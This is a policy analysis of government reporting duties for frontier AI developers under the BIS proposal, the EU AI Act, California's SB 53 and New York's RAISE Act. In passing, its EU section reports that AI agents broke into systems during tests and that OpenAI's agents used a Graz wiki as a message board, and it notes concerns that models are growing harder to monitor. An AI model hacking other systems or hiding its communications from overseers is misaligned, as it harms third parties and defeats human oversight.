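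dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report of 9 October, said that the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen confirmed this at a summit in Dublin the following week. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

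The clearest description of the questions comes from Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, who cites a Commission spokesperson. The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest

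Beyond the incidents themselves, the companies' answers to the last question could help the Commission judge how far it can rely on developers' own monitoring.

Uuk's newsletter of 24 November summarises an article that says the Commission had asked for "additional" information. This could mean a second round of letters in November, but the article more likely describes the October requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports Bloomberg's account of 4 December, which dates the requests to October and describes much the same questions.

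Both companies have replied, and the Commission told Bloomberg that it was still assessing their answers. People familiar with the matter said it was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. That would be about three months after its first letters on the incidents, much less time than BIS usually takes to complete a survey.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release and both break-ins happened during tests. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption could also limit what officials can ask. Article 91 only covers information needed to check compliance with the Act, so a developer could refuse to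 discuss an unreleased model. But OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to answer, so a court may first consider the exemption in a case about fines.

In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a report on another case under the standing duty to report incidents. OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company's leaders had reportedly known about this for weeks before it confirmed the case publicly. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report without undue delay. He said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

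### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, a point that BIS left open in its own proposal. The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

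A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

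This duty is unusual because most AI rules start to apply when a company releases a model. Officials could learn from the summaries about risks from models that the public has never seen. The default interval is three months, as in the BIS proposal, but a company may choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells the office in writing. The law requires only a summary of the company's own assessment and does not prescribe tests. It also does not give the office a power like the one in Article 91 to demand the full assessment if the summary lacks detail.

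Developers of any size above the compute threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is fairly narrow. It includes theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone may well fall outside the definition, even though the EU's rules might require a report.

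California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. That is a hundred times the maximum federal fine for refusing a BIS survey, but far less than the EU could impose on a company of the same size. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of reported incidents without identifying the companies.

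New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and later amended it to match California's more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not yet have to report under it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

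Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law. With several states collecting reports from the same few developers, each state may have incomplete information, and companies may have to describe one incident several times in different formats. One proposal would have the states share confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This could be cheaper than building a new system, and New York's new office will already be part of a financial regulator. But anyone who broke into a shared platform could read every state's reports.

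### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework through which developers can let the federal government examine advanced models before release. Companies with the most to hide can legally decline, so officials might learn the least about them.

On 29 September the White House added an Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Unlike BIS's proposal, the Accord asks companies to have someone from outside examine their safety arrangements.

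The table compares these arrangements with the 2024 proposal.

| Arrangement | Who answers | When | What they provide | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 (never in force) | US developers and cluster owners above compute thresholds | Every quarter, with detailed questions to follow | Training plans, clusters, protection of weights, red-team results | $10,000 fine and a year in prison for wilful refusal |
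| EU information requests (Article 91) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | When the Commission asks | Model documentation and anything else needed to check compliance | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU standing duties | Providers of the most advanced models | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to; promptly after a serious incident | Notice of the model; details of the incident and the response | Same as above |
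| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; only large ones send risk summaries | Every three months or on another agreed schedule; within 15 days of an incident | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Within 72 hours of an incident | Incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
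| US order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Before release | Access to advanced models | None |
| US Accord of September 2026 | Companies that sign up | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside audits | None |

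## The case for compulsory surveys

Supporters of compulsory surveys start from the problem that a government has very little time to prepare for a powerful new AI model if it first learns of the model from the company's blog. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) describes what officials could do with earlier notice. Government testers could keep staff free for the weeks after training ends. Cybersecurity agencies could plan their response to new kinds of attack, and police could plan for criminal misuse. Schools, universities and retraining services could start to adapt.

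### How the argument developed

The early-warning argument was originally more modest. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments continuously track AI through research papers, public benchmarks and tests of products already on sale. Clark worked at Anthropic, and the two said they did not want officials to have "privileged access" to companies' information. They thought public data could still give early warning, partly because the computing power behind a language model is a good guide to how useful or harmful it could be. They predicted that without such tracking, new AI products would surprise officials and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

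Later supporters wanted information that only the companies have. In April 2024, Noam Kolt and nine co-authors, two of them at Google DeepMind, suggested in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, dangerous abilities and near misses. They pointed out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broadly capable models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reports on upcoming training runs might have warned the drafters.

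The US Commerce Department made the same argument in September 2024, when BIS announced its proposed quarterly reports. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the reports would help officials "keep pace with new developments in AI technology". Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler called them a system to "identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research".

Belfield adds that governments are more likely to overreact if they learn of a model late. Something like this may have happened in June 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), shortly after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that foreigners could use them only under a government licence. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everybody. The Commerce Department partly reversed its decision after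 about two and a half weeks of negotiations. If officials had received detailed information months earlier, they might have raised their concerns before the release. But a lack of information may not have caused the reaction, since Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks itself.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can control a dangerous model much more easily before it exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. A trained model is also easy to copy, and nobody has found a way to prove that a company has deleted every copy. This is a reason to collect information before training starts. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development and thinks nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to act, so he recommends compulsory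 reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles now. People who oppose a halt can accept much of this argument, because officials would need the same information to conclude that a halt was unnecessary.

### Why supporters don't rely on volunteers

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, more detailed information than they publish. They promised to do so only "as appropriate", so each company decides how much to send. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for sharing information with governments and other companies, because its policy relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". The developer aims to inform governments when it judges that a model poses a serious public danger it has not reduced. By then, officials would have lost most of the time they needed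 to prepare.

A company that volunteers bad news may also damage its reputation or help someone sue it, a risk that its silent competitors avoid. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists the resulting reluctance to go first among the main obstacles to voluntary reporting. A compulsory survey reduces the problem because every company surveyed has to answer.

Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, warns against confusing the regular exchange of safety information with incident reporting, and says the exchange depends heavily on trust and benefits both sides. This is a good reason to keep informal contacts alongside a survey. A developer might tell a trusted official about a vague worry that it would not put on a certified form. But a new chief executive or a new administration could end those conversations.

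The voluntary system in Washington also involves some pressure. Kessler told Congress that BIS can restrict the spread of a company's models if the company ignores the voluntary framework for sharing them before release, and that developers now know this. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. A compulsory survey would give all companies the same public duty, though it would not prevent such letters.

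### Comparing the answers

When officials put the same questions to every company, a vague answer stands out beside a precise one. Belfield hopes this would encourage the vaguer company to improve. Officials can also check whether one company's answers are consistent. Belfield suggests comparing the length of a training run with its computing power, the amount of data and the abilities the company expects, because these should be roughly in proportion.

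Suppose a developer says it will use a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for 90 days to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster could perform up to 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer would be using only 13% of that, although large training runs often reach around 40%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as other projects on the same machines, but officials would know to ask. This method can catch mistakes and careless lies, but officials would need an audit or other outside evidence to catch a false account whose figures agree.

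Safety test results are harder to compare because they depend on who ran the tests and how. In its comments on the proposed rule, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asked BIS to collect these details. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) recommended that companies supply an anonymous profile of each tester, covering expertise, experience, type of employer and conflicts of interest. Companies would also describe their methods and hand over the raw data, including any results they excluded as outliers.

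In an example from Chaudhry, a hundred biologists test how much a model helps someone develop a biological weapon, and on average they find a 10% improvement over other methods. Ten of them find a 20% improvement, and another ten find none. A company that reported only the average would leave out the 20% improvement, which is the most worrying result because a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

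### Faster reports and more sources

Chaudhry also thought quarterly reports were too slow for unforeseen dangerous abilities, and wanted companies to report these within a week of discovering them. Suppose testers at Fernhill, the invented developer in the earlier example, had found on 1 December that its model was unexpectedly good at breaking into computers. Fernhill released the model on 15 December. BIS would have known by 8 December under Chaudhry's rule, a week before the release, but might have had to wait until 19 February under its own proposal. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) similarly recommends that developers report early signs of dangerous abilities as soon as they identify them.

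The one-week rule covers only abilities that the company could not reasonably have expected, so Fernhill could avoid an urgent report by claiming that it had expected this one. Belfield's list of questions would help, because companies answering it would state before training what they expect the model to be able to do. Officials could then compare the discovery with the forecast.

The Institute made several other suggestions:

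- a quarterly update on each company's safety and security measures, including those for older models
- a confidential channel for employees who think their company's report is wrong or incomplete
- a register of large chip clusters, with reports from chip makers and data centres that officials could compare with developers' answers
- standards for chips that can confirm their own location, as a further check on the register

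BIS never finished the rule, so it adopted none of these.

### Low cost and no restrictions

Belfield argues that companies already hold all this information, because they could not plan a huge training run without it. BIS's estimate implied 333 hours of work a year for each of 15 companies. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost each company about $167,000, or less than 0.02% of a billion-dollar training run. The Institute's additions would make more work, but the cost would stay below 2% even if the hours rose a hundredfold. This argument applies only to the few companies that can afford such runs, and the cost of surveying small developers would be much harder to justify.

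Supporters also say that a survey restricts nothing. This is true of the survey itself, since Fernhill could have trained and released its model whatever BIS thought of its answers. But some supporters see reporting as a first step. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that advance notice of training runs could develop into compulsory risk assessments and eventually a requirement to get permission. Test reports could likewise lead to a requirement for government approval before release. Barnett describes his proposals as infrastructure that would make restraint possible later. Governments would need further rules for each of these steps, so a person can consistently support a survey and oppose the rest, but opponents have good reason to connect surveys with later restrictions.

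Survey questions can also change what companies do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Officials could then know less about dangerous abilities than they would without the survey.

### What officials could do with the answers

Survey answers are worth collecting if they could change a decision. BIS's proposal connected them mainly to defence, while Belfield suggests using them for security, testing and emergency planning.

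| What companies report | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|
| How many companies are developing advanced models, and how reliable those models are | Whether to support more development, and which models are fit for military products |
| How they protect model weights and data centres | Which companies need help from security agencies |
| When training will end, and who will test the model | Which models government specialists should test, and when |
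| Expected abilities and red-team results | Whether to prepare for new cyberattacks, biological threats or criminal misuse |
| Training compute, alongside the abilities found | Whether to change the threshold for reporting |

If officials knew early which companies were far behind on security, they could offer help before a valuable model existed. Belfield writes that a company trying to reach the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND would have to vet its staff more thoroughly and tighten access to its hardware and software. A private company might struggle to do this alone.

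Survey answers are less helpful for setting thresholds. If most models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, officials can raise it. But if a model below the threshold is dangerous, its developer does not have to report it, so officials would have to find out some other way.

Someone also has to pass the information to the people who make these decisions. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* proposes giving this job to one office. Developers would report to it before, during and after training, and the office would suggest actions to other parts of government.

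### Who would read the answers

Governments could collect all this information and do nothing with it. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a government might fund a "measurement body" with poor links to policymakers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a later paper by Kolt and others, lists what an agency needs if it is to use companies' reports: the ability to keep them secure and understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to act impartially.

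BIS has the legal power to demand survey answers but seems to lack the expertise to interpret them. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, Kessler (2026) described the agency's mission as safeguarding "our critical technology and supply chains". When committee members asked whether BIS had itself analyzed Anthropic's models, he said that this was the job of CAISI, another Commerce Department body, which tests advanced models. BIS may share survey answers within the government, so the two bodies could work together. But officials would have to plan for this, and CAISI would need enough staff to read the answers as well as test models.

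CAISI is small for such a job. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year, but Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger version would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, after set-up costs of at least $155 million. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and the increase alone is about 18 times CAISI's 2026 funding.

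Obernolte, a Republican, questioned the legal basis for the Biden administration's reporting requirement in 2024, so support for more government expertise extends well beyond those who favor compulsory surveys. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the right-leaning America First Policy Institute, similarly argues that the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee trends such as AI's rising demand for energy, which a small team of analysts could have predicted. This is a stronger argument for hiring analysts than for compelling companies to answer questions, because much of the evidence on energy was already public.

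CAISI's position is also insecure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes officials competing for control of AI policy and argues that Congress could protect CAISI by establishing it in law. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Officials could still act on unpublished findings, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had.

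Officials also need a rule for deciding when to act, which BIS did not include in its 2024 proposal. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic shows that the department can act quickly without one, and Kessler said such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. A House bill would go further and let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It is hard to specify which survey answers should lead to such a drastic step. Barnett admits that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that officials cannot easily translate a score into a level of risk.

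A more practical rule would be to require a closer look after a worrying answer. For example, if a company reported that its model gave novices substantial help with biological weapons, CAISI could be required to test the model within two weeks. Officials could order a test without being certain of the danger, but CAISI would need testers who were free to start.

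## The case against compulsory surveys

In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte challenged Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo over the reporting policy. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, reported the challenge under a headline calling the policy an "abuse" of the Defense Production Act. In July, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order on AI, which it called "dangerous" and said "hinders AI Innovation".

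Other free-market critics dislike the Act itself. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that rests on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He is mainly concerned with subsidies, but opponents of the AI reports similarly complain that a law for mobilising industry in wartime has become a way to supervise commercial software.

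Trade associations have been milder. In its comment on the 2024 proposal, CCIA focused on how BIS would protect the information. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 companies including leading AI developers and cloud providers, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the new voluntary framework was a "constructive, pro-innovation step". In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn 2026), he also asked Congress to give CAISI more money and a permanent basis in law. He opposed a different kind of compulsion, a bill requiring companies to track exported AI chips, because it would give foreign customers "the impression of deepening U.S. government control".

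The public comments on the BIS proposal may understate the opposition. BIS let commenters mark passages as confidential and file a second version without them for publication. A company worried about a specific weakness in its own security had good reason to do so.

### Does the law allow the questions?

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555). That section lets the President demand information from "any person" when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

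The government's other powers under the Act help show whether AI reports fit within it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two main ones. The government can make companies put its orders ahead of other customers', and it can offer loans, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of essential goods. Officials need facts about an industry to use either power well.

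An ordinary survey serves this purpose. In November 2026, for example, the Defense Department and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out which costs and delays are holding back 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America. The answers could show officials where to spend money.

Opponents can argue that AI safety reports differ from the usual section 705 study in two ways. First, a test of whether a chatbot helps a novice grow a pathogen does not measure how much the chatbot's developer could supply to the army. If possible misuse is enough to bring a product under section 705, BIS could demand safety reports from makers of drones, laboratory equipment or encryption software. Second, a study normally ends with a report, while BIS proposed to collect answers every quarter with no end date.

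The second argument is fairly weak. Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that the studies are one example of what the President may do. Congress also let the President require reports and record-keeping "by regulation", which is a natural way to set up a recurring duty.

The first argument is stronger, but the definition of national defence is broad. It covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. A model that finds software flaws automatically could help someone attack a power grid, so a question about that ability is easy to connect to national defence. BIS also had a reasonable case for asking about reliability and theft, because the armed forces might buy the models.

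The proposal's final topic was the hardest to justify. BIS wanted to be able to ask for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, even where the risk had no obvious military relevance. A court might limit these questions while upholding the rest of the rule.

Two Supreme Court decisions would affect a legal challenge. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret unclear laws themselves rather than defer to the agency that applies them. This helps opponents, although judges must still respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted, and section 705 contains the words "in his discretion". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. At $500 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours implies a cost of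 $2.5 million a year. That is tiny for a federal rule, so opponents would have to rely on the rule's political importance.

Opponents can also argue that a survey would partly duplicate data that agencies already have, and this argument has become stronger since 2024. Section 705 requires officials to define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *§4555 Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*. California now collects risk summaries and incident reports from large developers, and CAISI tests some models. BIS could reply that neither source covers every company's training plans, clusters and security, but it would first have to compare its questions with the existing data and probably drop some questions.

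No court appears to have ruled on any of this, since BIS never finished the rule. Based only on the wording of the Defense Production Act of 1950, BIS would probably win a case about a single survey of AI companies. A permanent system of safety reports would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, and a short law from Congress expressly allowing it would be much safer than relying on the 1950 act.

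### Has section 705 expired?

Section 705 is in force as of 5 December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. Congress has always given most of the Act an expiry date, and in the past year it has renewed the Act for only a few months at a time.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress extended it in November to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence authorisation act then moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending law, published on the government's govinfo site, set the current date. The House passed it by 370 votes to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

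Even if Congress misses the next deadline to renew the Act, BIS may keep its power to send surveys. Section 705 lets the President demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Read literally, this would extend the power until December 2028.

A company could object that section 705 expires with most of the Act. Section 705 is not among the four provisions exempt from the expiry date, so its two-year extension might lapse with it. The government would reply that this reading makes the extension pointless. Courts usually try to avoid such a result, so the government has the better argument, but a company that wanted to delay its answers could still litigate the question.

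A long lapse is unlikely. Congress has reauthorised parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years (1990–91 and 2025).

The proposed DPA Modernization Act would extend the law to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August. The bill would let the government put its orders first only in declared emergencies and disasters. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, so the committee seems comfortable with presidents requiring companies to provide information.

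### A file worth stealing

BIS itself described the information it wanted as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. It had not settled these questions when it published the proposal.

A spy who wants to know how American developers protect their models currently has to investigate each company separately. A full set of answers to the BIS survey would describe every company's defences, training plans and cluster locations, so a spy who obtained it could choose the company with the weakest protection. The spy would still have to break into that company to get the model weights, which the answers would not include, but would know much better how to do it.

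This worry is realistic for the Commerce Department in particular. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Raimondo's email account. A year later, BIS proposed that companies send their quarterly notices to an ordinary departmental email address. The notices would have been short, and BIS could have chosen a safer channel for the detailed answers. But even a notice would reveal that a company was planning an exceptionally large training run.

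Section 705(d) of the Act, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 4555 investigations records reports subpoenas right to counsel*, bars officials from publishing or disclosing a company's information if the company asks for confidential treatment or the President decides that the information is confidential. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The rule was designed to deter officials from passing a company's secrets to people such as competitors or journalists. It does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them, and its penalties do not apply to an official who loses a file through carelessness.

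The President can override the rule in the interest of national defence, without the company's consent. A president might use this power to warn the public about a dangerous model, or to embarrass a company that had fallen out of favour. Opponents who generally distrust presidential power under the Act have reason to worry about the second use.

The explicit exemption from public-records requests that CCIA wanted would have been useful reassurance, but the answers already have considerable protection. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information and material that another law specifically protects. A request for a developer's answers to the January 2024 survey would probably produce nothing of value.

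The same person would have a much better claim to the blank questionnaire, the number of companies that received it, and at least some of the correspondence about how officials planned to use the answers. No company supplied any of this in confidence, so section 705(d) does not explain why BIS has published so little about its survey.

BIS could reduce the danger of theft by collecting less. It could ask whether a company meets a named security standard instead of asking it to describe each defence. For the most sensitive questions, officials could read documents at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions. But officials would learn less from a yes-or-no answer about whether the defences would work, and office visits require more staff than BIS uses for its surveys. Before sending the questions, BIS would have to decide which details it needed.

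### Who bears the cost

BIS's estimate implies about 83 hours of work per company each quarter if 15 companies report, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. Who has to do the work may be a bigger problem than the total, because the people who run a company's security are often the best people to describe it. Lawyers would also want to check every answer, since a false one could lead to prosecution.

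Opponents fear that the fixed costs of answering a survey favour large companies, which already have compliance departments. A company with 200 employees would need nearly as many hours to describe one training run as a company with 200,000. This argument is right in principle, and it is a serious objection to surveying small developers.

But very few small developers could have reached BIS's threshold. Suppose a company rents chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and keeps them 40% busy. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost nearly $140 million. Under the standard BIS cited in the Federal Register, a small firm can have at most $47 million in annual revenue, so even the largest would have to spend about three years' revenue on one run.

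This protection weakens as computing becomes cheaper. If the price of computation fell by 90 percent, the same run would cost $14 million, and a well-funded start-up or a university could afford it. BIS planned to update its thresholds but did not promise to raise them as prices fell. Tying the threshold to a training run's cost as well as its size would answer most of the objection about small firms.

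BIS's 2024 estimate also leaves out the similar reports that developers now write for the European Commission and American states. Accepting copies of those reports would save time, but officials would find the answers harder to compare.

### From questions to permission

Opponents also fear that a reporting duty will gradually become a licence requirement. Some supporters, such as Haydn Belfield, openly hope for this, so the fear is reasonable.

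The history of the Defense Production Act gives some support to the concern that a president might stretch section 705. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence more than once, adding emergency preparedness and later critical infrastructure, and the pending bill would add public health emergencies. Presidents have also found new uses for the Act without new legislation. In July 2025, the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its shares and become its largest shareholder. The department relied on a section of the Act that does not explicitly mention buying shares.

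Still, officials cannot use section 705 to stop a company from training or releasing a model. They would need another power for that, and they could use it without conducting a survey first. No compulsory survey of AI companies was in force when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its licence letter in June 2026.

BIS also handles export licences, and section 705(d) does not stop it from using survey answers in licensing decisions. A developer that reported an alarming test result might therefore lose its foreign customers, while a competitor that had tested less thoroughly would not.

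Congress could deal with this by limiting how officials use the answers. The pending bill offers a model, since it would bar the President from using information collected through section 705 to obtain sensitive personal data. A similar ban on using survey answers in licensing decisions would probably make companies more candid. But if a company reported a serious danger, BIS would be forbidden to act on it. Officials could avoid this problem by basing any restriction on a follow-up test instead of the answer itself.

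### Would volunteers be more candid?

Opponents of compulsory surveys prefer voluntary cooperation. A compulsory survey could produce more answers but less useful information if lawyers remove every vague concern from the form before the company certifies it.

Some evidence supports this view. The government tests that found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards were voluntary, and BIS did not propose anything as thorough. Both companies also voluntarily told European officials about their agents' break-ins.

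Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system has collected many accounts of near misses that officials probably would not have heard about otherwise.

However, pilots' voluntary reports supplement compulsory accident investigations, so the aviation system is a better argument for having both kinds of reporting than for relying on volunteers. The reports also come from individuals, who may admit mistakes that their employers would prefer to hide. An AI company deciding what to tell the government has to consider its share price and its competitors.

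Voluntary cooperation also needs legal support. Flynn says the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides critical protections because it reduces companies' risk of being sued when they share information about cyber threats. If he is right, a government that wants AI companies to disclose problems voluntarily should first promise that the information will not be used against them. The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026, the same day as section 705, so the US government could briefly lose a legal basis for both voluntary sharing and compulsory surveys.

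Some evidence also counts against relying on voluntary disclosure. The companies voluntarily disclosed information about the break-ins, but the EU's AI Office still sent formal requests for more. OpenAI reportedly took weeks to confirm the Graz incident publicly. These companies cooperate with governments more than most, so a company that avoids officials would presumably volunteer less.

None of these examples compares what a company told a government under compulsion with what it told the same government voluntarily. BIS is well placed to make that comparison. It could compare the answers from January 2024 with what the same companies had volunteered to other parts of the government at the time, and publish a count of the important facts that appeared in only one set, without naming anyone.

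## The case for checking the answers independently

Whether a survey is mandatory or voluntary, officials learn only what a company knows or believes about itself and chooses to disclose. Supporters of independent checks don't object to surveys, but they want officials to use the answers to decide what to investigate, and to base serious decisions on them only after someone outside the company has checked them.

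*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies this idea to SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later laws, because legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting too long may leave people unprotected.

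So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The state office receives summaries of risk assessments and cannot demand the full versions. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two further laws, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

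### Four ways an answer can be wrong

A company may not know the answer. If a thief copied the model weights of Fernhill, the invented developer, without leaving a trace, its managers would report in good faith that nobody had stolen them.

A survey question may be ambiguous. If officials ask Fernhill how many models its staff use, it could truthfully answer "one" or "thirty". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer usually has many versions of a model: copies saved during training, research versions, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers.

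The answer may be selective. Asked about security, Fernhill describes the login checks and abuse monitoring on its public service, all of which work well. It does not mention that dozens of contractors can access the servers where it stores the weights. Each sentence is accurate, but an official who reads them will underestimate how easily someone could steal the model.

The answer may be false. Fernhill says it has no other large training run under way, while it is secretly training a second model on rented chips.

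Penalties for false statements mainly help deter deliberate lies. The general US federal law on false statements allows up to five years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was untrue. Penalties can also discourage selective answers if the question is precise and the law punishes misleading omissions, as EU law does. They don't help with ambiguous questions, which officials have to clarify themselves. The EU can also fine companies for negligence, which gives them a reason to search their records before answering, but the threat of a fine can't help a company report a theft it had no means of detecting.

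A penalty for false answers does little to deter lying if nobody checks the answers. Suppose officials discover one false answer in twenty. California's maximum fine of $1 million would then cost a dishonest developer $50,000 on average, and the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would cost €30 million on average. Audits that doubled the chance of discovery would double both figures without any change in the law.

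### What BIS learned about chips

Eight days before it announced the AI survey, BIS announced a compulsory survey on older computer chips. The Commerce Secretary wanted to know how much American industry depended on Chinese chip factories. Unlike the AI survey, the chip survey led to published results.

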